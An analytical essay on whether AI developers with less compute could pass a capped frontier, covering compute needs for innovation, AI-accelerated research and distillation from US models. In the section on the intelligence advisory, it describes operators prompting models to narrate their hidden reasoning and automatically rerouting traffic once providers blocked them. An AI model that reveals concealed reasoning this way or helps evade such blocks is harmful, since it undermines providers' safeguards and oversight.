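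Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes the most extreme claim about how little compute human-level AI could eventually need. Byrnes quotes him as saying he would not be surprised if humans eventually figured out how to run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though he doesn't know whether getting fairly close would take a hundred years or a thousand. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, and doubts that the 286's 16 megabytes of addressable memory could hold enough knowledge.

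### Diminishing returns and data

Progress in efficiency could become too slow to matter long before it reached any physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because new ideas get harder to find. If AI research follows the same pattern, a trailing developer with a constant research budget would improve more slowly each year, whereas the crossing-time formula assumes a constant rate. However, cheap AI systems that do research might make up for the growing difficulty.

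So far, AI agents seem to exhaust the easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, and stronger agents may get further.

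Some kinds of improvement have limits. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better engineering can at most double its speed on that chip. Each limit applies to only one technique, though, and a new learning algorithm can avoid them.

Training data might also limit trailing developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They suspect that filtering pretraining data gives a one-time boost, while developers may be able to keep producing data for later training, partly with AI's help. A trailing developer without good data might therefore stop improving even if its algorithms kept advancing. But Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress reduces the need for data. The kind of AI Byrnes expects would also avoid the problem entirely.

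Estimates of how much software can still improve are little more than guesses. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already reasonably efficient, and a commenter on it expects software alone to yield between a tenfold and a thousandfold improvement before progress depends on slow, expensive changes to hardware. If improvements of that size worked at any scale, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a frozen frontier without more chips. An academic group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would still need at least ten times as much compute as it has.

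## Whether new methods can be found without the leading labs' compute

Using an efficient method takes much less compute than discovering one. A developer that reads about a better optimiser can adopt it by changing a few lines of code, but the optimiser's inventors had to train models with and without it to show it worked. If discovery requires the leading labs' compute, trailing developers would find few new methods after a frontier cap, and those whose compute wasn't growing would struggle to pass the frozen frontier.

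### What 36 innovations took to develop

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones when they came out and their developers had explained their training in detail.

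For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations, by adding up the compute for every model the researchers trained, and the hardware capacity, meaning the combined speed of their chips. The 2017 Transformer paper, for example, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including its ablations. The work was done on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together have less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, the Nvidia chip Barnett uses for comparison.

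| Innovation | Year | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (splits a model's memory across chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (combines ways of dividing training among chips) | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | not reported |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
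| Multi-head latent attention (DeepSeek's memory-saving attention) | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | not reported |

Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check whether the answer was still right. But some of the nine needed hundreds of chips for a short time, because they were designed to make large clusters work well.

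Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. Either capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 or capping hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

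The two limits differ more than the matching results suggest. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do in about a week. A group that ran those chips for a year would have about 50 times GPT-2's training compute for experiments.

Compute requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, total operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. The compute a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

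All eight of the catalogue's innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2. Their median was about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s over a year but a cluster of 1,000 less than four days. Barnett's result that half of the innovations would have been possible is an average over roughly a decade, and is therefore much too high for recent work.

If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. That many FLOP is a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A Chinese company could afford it, but most university groups could not. Academics account for seven of the 36 innovations, and only one of theirs dates from 2024.

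DeepSeek accounts for five of the eight innovations from 2024, although one of the five was a test of an existing method. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so the catalogue probably overstates the Chinese share. Even so, it shows that a trailing developer can find useful methods with much less compute than the leaders have.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the final papers, leaving out failed ideas and unpublished early tests. Each innovation therefore took more compute than he counted, and a limit would have ruled out more of them. This does not change his main result much. Even if every innovation had taken ten times as many operations, the number within GPT-2's compute would fall only from about 20 to 15, because nine needed almost no compute and several others needed very little.

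Leaving out later tests at scale biases the result in the same direction. Many papers introduce a method using small models, and other researchers later show that it still works in large ones. Barnett counts the compute used for the first paper but not for the later checks, which can take far more. He also leaves out the earlier research behind each innovation, but this matters much less for a trailing developer, which can read that research, than it would for a country starting from nothing.

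The effect of leaving out closed laboratories is harder to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work at the largest scale, so their unpublished methods may have taken more compute to develop than anything in the catalogue. Post-training could shift the result either way. It used to take much less compute than pretraining, which suggests that new post-training methods also took less compute to find, but companies now use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

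Thirteen of the 36 entries have no hardware figure, including all eight from 2024. The finding about eight H100s is therefore based only on older innovations, which makes it the weaker of the two findings.

The catalogue is biased toward overstating how much compute discovery requires, because researchers with plenty of compute may have used much more than they needed. Under a limit, they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Some of the 2.5-fold annual growth may also reflect bigger budgets.

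The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the historical efficiency gain to two of them, the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data. The correction took about 2,600 times as much compute to discover as the Transformer, because it required training hundreds of models of different sizes. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the discovery of the Transformer, the more valuable of the two, but not the correction.

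Most of these biases make discovery seem to need less compute than it does. Barnett's figures are good evidence that useful methods can be found with modest hardware, but they don't show that progress would continue at half its former speed under a strict limit.

### How much compute laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies' budgets are less encouraging for small developers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, whose combined spending on compute in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

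A company with few chips would presumably put more of them into its final model if small experiments were enough. Its choice to spend them on experiments instead is fairly strong evidence that the experiments are valuable, but not that discovery would stop without them. An experiment that produces a method three months sooner may be worth a lot to these companies because they are racing competitors. A trailing developer approaching a capped leader could run the same experiments more slowly and still find the methods.

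Epoch AI also points out that companies with plenty of compute produced many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Frontier companies can also pay more for talent. DeepSeek's attention method and its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, are counterexamples, and a shortage of compute may encourage this kind of work. Companies with enormous training runs lose a lot when a risky design fails, so they may prefer proven ones. Overall, Epoch AI thinks companies with little compute are unlikely to find new methods faster than the leaders. But under a frontier cap, they would be trying to improve on a fixed target, so they wouldn't need to find new methods faster than the leaders.

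Results from small experiments also do not always hold at larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

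A group with few chips could also discover a useful method and discard it, because a method whose gains depend on scale may look useless in a small test. Large laboratories have enough experimental compute to test promising ideas at several scales before deciding whether to keep them.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker set out how experiments and algorithms depend on each other in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations:

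Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50 per cent reliability, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to add experimental compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. So if training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

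Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly the same methods at different sizes. The log of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of training compute, as the model predicts. They call this evidence limited, and it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

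Whitfill and colleagues' projected dates are already outdated because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, whereas METR now measures a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month by about autumn 2027. The estimated delays also depend on the old rate, but the link between compute growth and progress may still hold.

A trailing developer with no compute growth at all is a harder case than the one they forecast. In their second equation, algorithms keep improving when E is constant, but more and more slowly:

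(A/A₀)^β = 1 + βgt

Here A₀ is the starting efficiency, g is the initial logarithmic growth rate and t is the number of years. A developer whose algorithms initially improve 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate for the field, would close a tenfold gap in under two years if that rate stayed constant. With β at 0.5, it would take about three and a half years, and with β at 1, about seven. These values of β are only illustrative, but they show that the crossing times calculated earlier for developers without compute growth are probably too short. However, the model has no ceiling, so efficiency keeps rising for as long as the experiments continue.

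The main weakness of the model is its assumption that compute is the only input that limits research. Its appendix adds research labour, L:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

The exponent α is labour's share of the contribution to research. If labour grows fast enough, it can make up for slow growth in experimental compute. This effect seemed minor when labour meant hiring people, who are expensive and take years to train, but AI systems that do research could increase labour much faster.

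### Using frozen models as researchers

The models that a frontier cap would leave in use can already do a lot of research. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

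Faster code reduces the compute each experiment needs, so AI labour can replace some compute directly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, from the commentator newsletter scaling01, makes this point about kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. Each new architecture needs a series of experiments, which waste much of the hardware's capacity until someone writes efficient kernels for it. The newsletter places the Chinese model Kimi K3 at the frontier of kernel writing, alongside Anthropic's Fable 5. It doesn't conclude that Kimi has caught up in general, but a trailing developer with Kimi would not need an American company's help to write kernels. A laboratory's carefully tuned code leaves less room for improvement than the code in Anthropic's test, where even a person could find a fourfold speedup in a day.

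Choosing experiments better would also save compute. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest the next step. Another model, which was shown how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately selected researchers' mistakes, the comparison favours the models and is better evidence that they are improving than that they choose better than people.

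The best evidence about AI's effect on research as a whole is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The article puts the acceleration itself at 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The acceleration estimate drops to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other companies.

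Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling research labour. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four- to ninefold.

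Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the roughly 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff report, though people are not very good at estimating their own productivity. If she is right, experiments are already holding research back, since Anthropic has something like ten times the effective labour but gets only two to three times the progress in methods.

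Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives experiments a larger role. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but training compute is separate from the compute used for research. Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become several times more productive would have good reason to expand research compute to match. He uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

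software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, AI labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain they produce together, so METR's 80 per cent becomes 44 per cent. Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, so his calculation shows what would follow from such an expansion but doesn't establish its size. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic can also buy more chips when it needs them, which many trailing developers can't.

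### Whether experiments would still limit trailing developers

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much frozen models could help trailing developers. A laboratory with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would find new methods at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. If AI then multiplied the laboratory's labour by ten, it would find them about 1.3 times as fast as the leader did before AI assistance. In the earlier example with no compute growth and β at 1, the tenfold increase in labour would cut the time needed to close a tenfold gap from seven years to about two.

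An academic group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's research compute would work at under 2 per cent of the leader's speed, even if it had as many researchers. Multiplying its labour by ten would raise that to about 6 per cent. To match the leader's former speed, the group would need nearly 1,900 times the leader's labour, which would itself require computing power.

The formula may overestimate what both developers can achieve, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute. A group that already has more good ideas than it can test gains little from AI that thinks of more, unless the AI also reduces the compute each test needs or picks better tests. Anthropic says that AI has nearly eliminated the human time needed to carry out research, but not the compute, and that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast.

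AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to widen their lead by running more copies of the best models than anyone else can. A frontier cap could reverse this advantage if it made companies devote all their computing power to customers, as AI Futures Project suggests. The chips that now run Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal research would then run models for anyone willing to pay, including trailing developers. The extra supply would probably make AI labour cheaper at a time when the leaders could no longer use it to get ahead.

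Experiments would therefore probably remain the main limit on discovery, and the limit would matter more as labour became cheaper. A company with thousands of chips would make slower progress, while a university group might find very few of the methods that require testing at scale. The frozen models would also get no better at research after the cap, while new ideas became harder to find. Cotra notes that Anthropic needs ever more help from AI just to keep its present pace, and it gets that help from successively better models. A trailing developer using a frozen model would get one large increase in research labour per copy, and no further increase in quality until it trained a better model itself.

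## How much trailing developers depend on the leaders' work

A developer with few chips can avoid much of the experimentation by waiting for a leading laboratory to find something that works and then copying it. If trailing developers make most of their progress this way, a frontier cap would slow them even though no rule applied to them.

### The case for dependence

Chinese laboratories have roughly a tenth of the compute of their American competitors, yet their models trail by only a few months. Copying would explain this. The leaders pay for failed experiments and expert-written training data, and they take the risk of trying ideas that may not work, while the followers pay only to reproduce the results. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to do that work and take those risks themselves, with a tenth of the compute. The United States could therefore slow AI everywhere by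 passing a domestic law, without negotiating a treaty.

*America First* goes further and suggests that American companies might need to slow only the capabilities they make public, because trailing developers copy what they can see. The companies' internal research could continue at close to its old pace, which would preserve the American lead. This would suit the companies, but it would not strictly be a frontier cap, because the most capable AI in existence would keep improving.

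AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined foreign government, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China getting the technology right after they do. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when those capabilities arrived. The group still prefers an international agreement, which it thinks could provide years, and perhaps decades, of extra time.

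Leading laboratories make similar claims about dependence for a different purpose. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic wants to use this dependence to extend the American lead. It competes with the Chinese companies it accuses, so its claims about how much they owe to copying warrant some caution.

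Even if all of this is right, a follower would still have the answers, methods, employees and weights it had obtained before the leaders stopped, and in some cases it could go on collecting more.

### Distillation

The saving from distillation is large but hard to measure. Epoch AI studied the results when DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

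| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the GPQA scores and hundreds of times as much or more to match the MATH scores. This difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much distillation helps. The smaller models' scores also dropped far more on AIME and GPQA than on MATH.

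Epoch AI relies on looser comparisons to estimate how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements contributed to that saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

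Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, to fine-tune Qwen models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had 20 billion.

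A frontier cap would not end distillation immediately, because the frozen models would still be on sale. The benefit would fade as the student approached the teacher's level, and it would end sooner if companies withdrew their best models or sold them only to selected customers. Even then, the answers already collected would remain useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model. The researchers could reuse those examples without querying o1 again.

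If trailing developers could no longer get worked solutions from leading models, they would need another source. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, compares distillation to paying mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write down their reasoning, as Western laboratories do. The author thinks Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper and easier than hiring people, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work.

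Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* is less sure that the substitute exists yet. After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, its author found no full data industry, and one team had given up on local vendors because the quality was poor. But supplying data is much easier than building advanced chipmaking machines, so the author expects the industry to appear if there is demand. Losing distillation would be "a temporary setback", mostly for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, since laboratories inside large technology companies can draw on their parent's data.

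### Methods, staff and proof that something works

Trailing developers can often rebuild an invention from very little information. Epoch AI's clearest example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program. Within seven months, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. The team published on the same day that DeepMind released the full details.

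Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI released o1 in 2024, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

In both cases the followers benefited from knowing that it could be done. A laboratory that has seen a competitor succeed can put far more people and chips on the same problem than it would risk on an unproven idea. Under a frontier cap, followers would still have this confidence about capabilities already demonstrated, but the leaders would demonstrate no new ones. A trailing developer trying to go beyond the capped frontier would have to decide for itself which unproven ideas to pursue.

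The supply of methods to copy would run out more slowly. Trailing developers may not yet have used everything in the published papers, and leaks could continue for as long as the leaders held unpublished results. The supply would shrink as trailing developers caught up with what the leaders knew when they stopped.

Staff who change companies carry the most detailed knowledge, including which approaches failed. A cap might increase this flow at first, because researchers who wanted to keep building stronger models could do so only at a developer the cap did not cover. However, the difference in pay discourages such moves. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Departing employees' knowledge would also go out of date as the field advanced without their former employers.

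These channels all run in both directions. Researchers also move from smaller companies to larger ones, and leading laboratories read their followers' papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that learns of a new method on the day of release still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader normally keeps improving. Under a frontier cap, the leader would not keep pulling ahead, so copying could close more of the gap than it does now, up to what the leaders had already discovered.

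### Released weights

Released model weights are the most durable resource trailing developers get from others, and a developer can distil from them without an account with the model's provider. Academics and small companies benefit most because they can't afford to pretrain a large model.

Most of the weights trailing developers now use don't come from American leaders. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1 per cent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 per cent by February 2026. A cap on American laboratories would leave Alibaba free to release better models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. But two months earlier, Anthropic had said Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models closed, so this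 supply may not last.

American developers learn from Chinese models too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on them. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital. If American leaders stopped, a university group could continue to improve by following Chinese companies. It would still depend heavily on other developers' models, but not on the ones the cap had frozen.

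### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the strongest official claim that Chinese developers depend on the leaders' work. Their advisory said that industrial-scale distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They argued that distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual costs of computing, electricity and basic research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

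The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* details the accusations. Moonshot allegedly took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi series from mid-2025, and Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Some operators asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover the hidden chain of thought. When a company blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another. The agencies also pointed out that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

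Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found evidence that distillation is widespread. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, and researchers at the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to distil American models.

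Sources in the same investigation disagree about how much distillation achieved. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure for its contribution, which can't be calculated from the number of exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Lambert considers DeepSeek's total too small to have mattered much to its next model. However, Anthropic may have missed other traffic, and DeepSeek could have used other companies' models.

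The methods Chinese developers have invented are better evidence that they don't depend fully on the leaders. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens, so processing long texts takes much less memory. Its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against other answers the model gave to the same problem, so DeepSeek doesn't need to train a second large network to judge them. DeepSeek could not have obtained either method by collecting Claude's answers, because a model's answers don't reveal a new attention design or training algorithm.

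Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He cited DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Z.AI has also adopted, and a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. He added that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022.

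The argument intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The White House said that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Lambert concluded that distillation from closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He based this on the model's quality, Moonshot's disclosures about its design and meetings with its staff. That evidence shows considerable skill, but it doesn't rule out large-scale distillation, which a skilled team can also do.

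Lambert (posting as natolambert) gives a stronger argument in *How distillation is used today*, based on how developers build models. Distilled answers help mostly at the start of fine-tuning, when a model learns what good reasoning looks like in a new subject. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. As this later training has grown, distilled answers have contributed a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models are now good enough to replace closed ones in many cases.

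The agencies and their critics may be describing different things. A company can use distilled data in nearly every model, which would make distillation central to its strategy, and still lose only a few months if it had to do without. The evidence for widespread copying is strong, but nobody has shown that these companies would make almost no progress without American models, as the ceiling thesis requires.

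### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to give a high probability to the teacher's answers. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p_student(y | x)

where x is a question and y is an answer written by the teacher. With unlimited data and a large enough student, the average loss is lowest when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. At that point it makes the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does, and more copying can't improve it.

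Developers can get more from distillation by checking the teacher model's answers before training a student on them. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem on 20 per cent of its attempts. Ten attempts will include at least one correct solution about 89 per cent of the time. If a developer trains the student only on the correct solutions, it can learn to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers. Lambert observes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. He therefore rejects the claim that distillation could never let Chinese models pass American ones.

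Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't require a teacher model. With GRPO, for example, a model might make 16 attempts at a programming problem, four of which pass the tests. Correct attempts score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the four attempts that beat the average more likely and the other 12 less likely. Because the score depends on whether the program works, the developer doesn't need answers from an American company, and training can continue after the model surpasses every existing one. The developer must generate the attempts with its own model, which takes most of the computation.

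If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so distilled examples help get a new model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that developers usually struggle more to build varied tasks and reliable checks that a model can't cheat, which they have to do themselves even if they distill. DeepSeek also trained an early version of R1 from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it learned to reason.

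Microsoft repeated the demonstration at a much higher level in 2026. It trained a model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, without showing it any examples of reasoning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The model was competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. Microsoft did not distill other companies' models. It also tried to remove AI-written text from its data, though the Zyphra researcher doubts that anyone could now remove every example of a model's reasoning from text collected online.

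MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer behind the frontier can build a strong reasoning model without distillation, which means training on the answers of another company's model. It doesn't show that a small developer could do this, because pretraining alone took about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model also didn't pass the frontier. The Microsoft team argues that abilities copied through distillation are less robust and make a poorer basis for long periods of reinforcement learning. If so, a company that had relied on distillation might have to rebuild part of its training after a cap before it could improve its models much further.

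Kimi K3 comes closest to being a distilled model that outscored some of the models it was distilled from. At its release it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used in K3's training. If Moonshot did distil earlier Claude and GPT models, as the agencies allege, K3 went on to outscore them. But Chinese companies tend to tune their models for benchmarks, by Lambert's own account, and a joint US–UK government assessment put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

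The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Blocking it could leave later models further behind, but existing models would keep the abilities they had already gained. Interconnected accepts that a distilled model can't exceed its teacher, but argues that the company behind it can still overtake the teacher's developer, because capable engineers can learn from a better model and then improve on it by other means.

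Epoch AI similarly argues that copying methods and distilling models mainly help a developer catch up, and that only its own innovations give it a chance of overtaking. Catching up still matters because it gives the developer a better model to innovate from. A Chinese laboratory that had distilled a frozen American model could apply reinforcement learning to the copy without first repeating all the work that produced the original. Progress would probably come soonest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In research planning, persuasion or political judgement, where checking is much harder, having no better model to distil could hold the laboratory back for longer.

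### How much of their progress would stop

Moonshot says that design changes and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This figure helps to estimate how much a large Chinese laboratory can improve by its own efforts. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about half of a sixfold yearly improvement, which is the Epoch AI estimate used in the crossing-time table. It is about 80 per cent of a threefold improvement and 30 per cent of a twentyfold one. If everything beyond this gain came from the leaders, Moonshot would depend on them for between about 20 and 70 per cent of its progress in efficiency.

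That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Moonshot's data recipes may include distilled answers, and some of its methods came from elsewhere. For instance, K3's attention design builds on ideas from academics, who could keep developing new ones under a cap on the leading laboratories. On the other hand, the 2.5-fold figure may leave out much of Moonshot's progress from reinforcement learning. That figure is also Moonshot's description of its own product.

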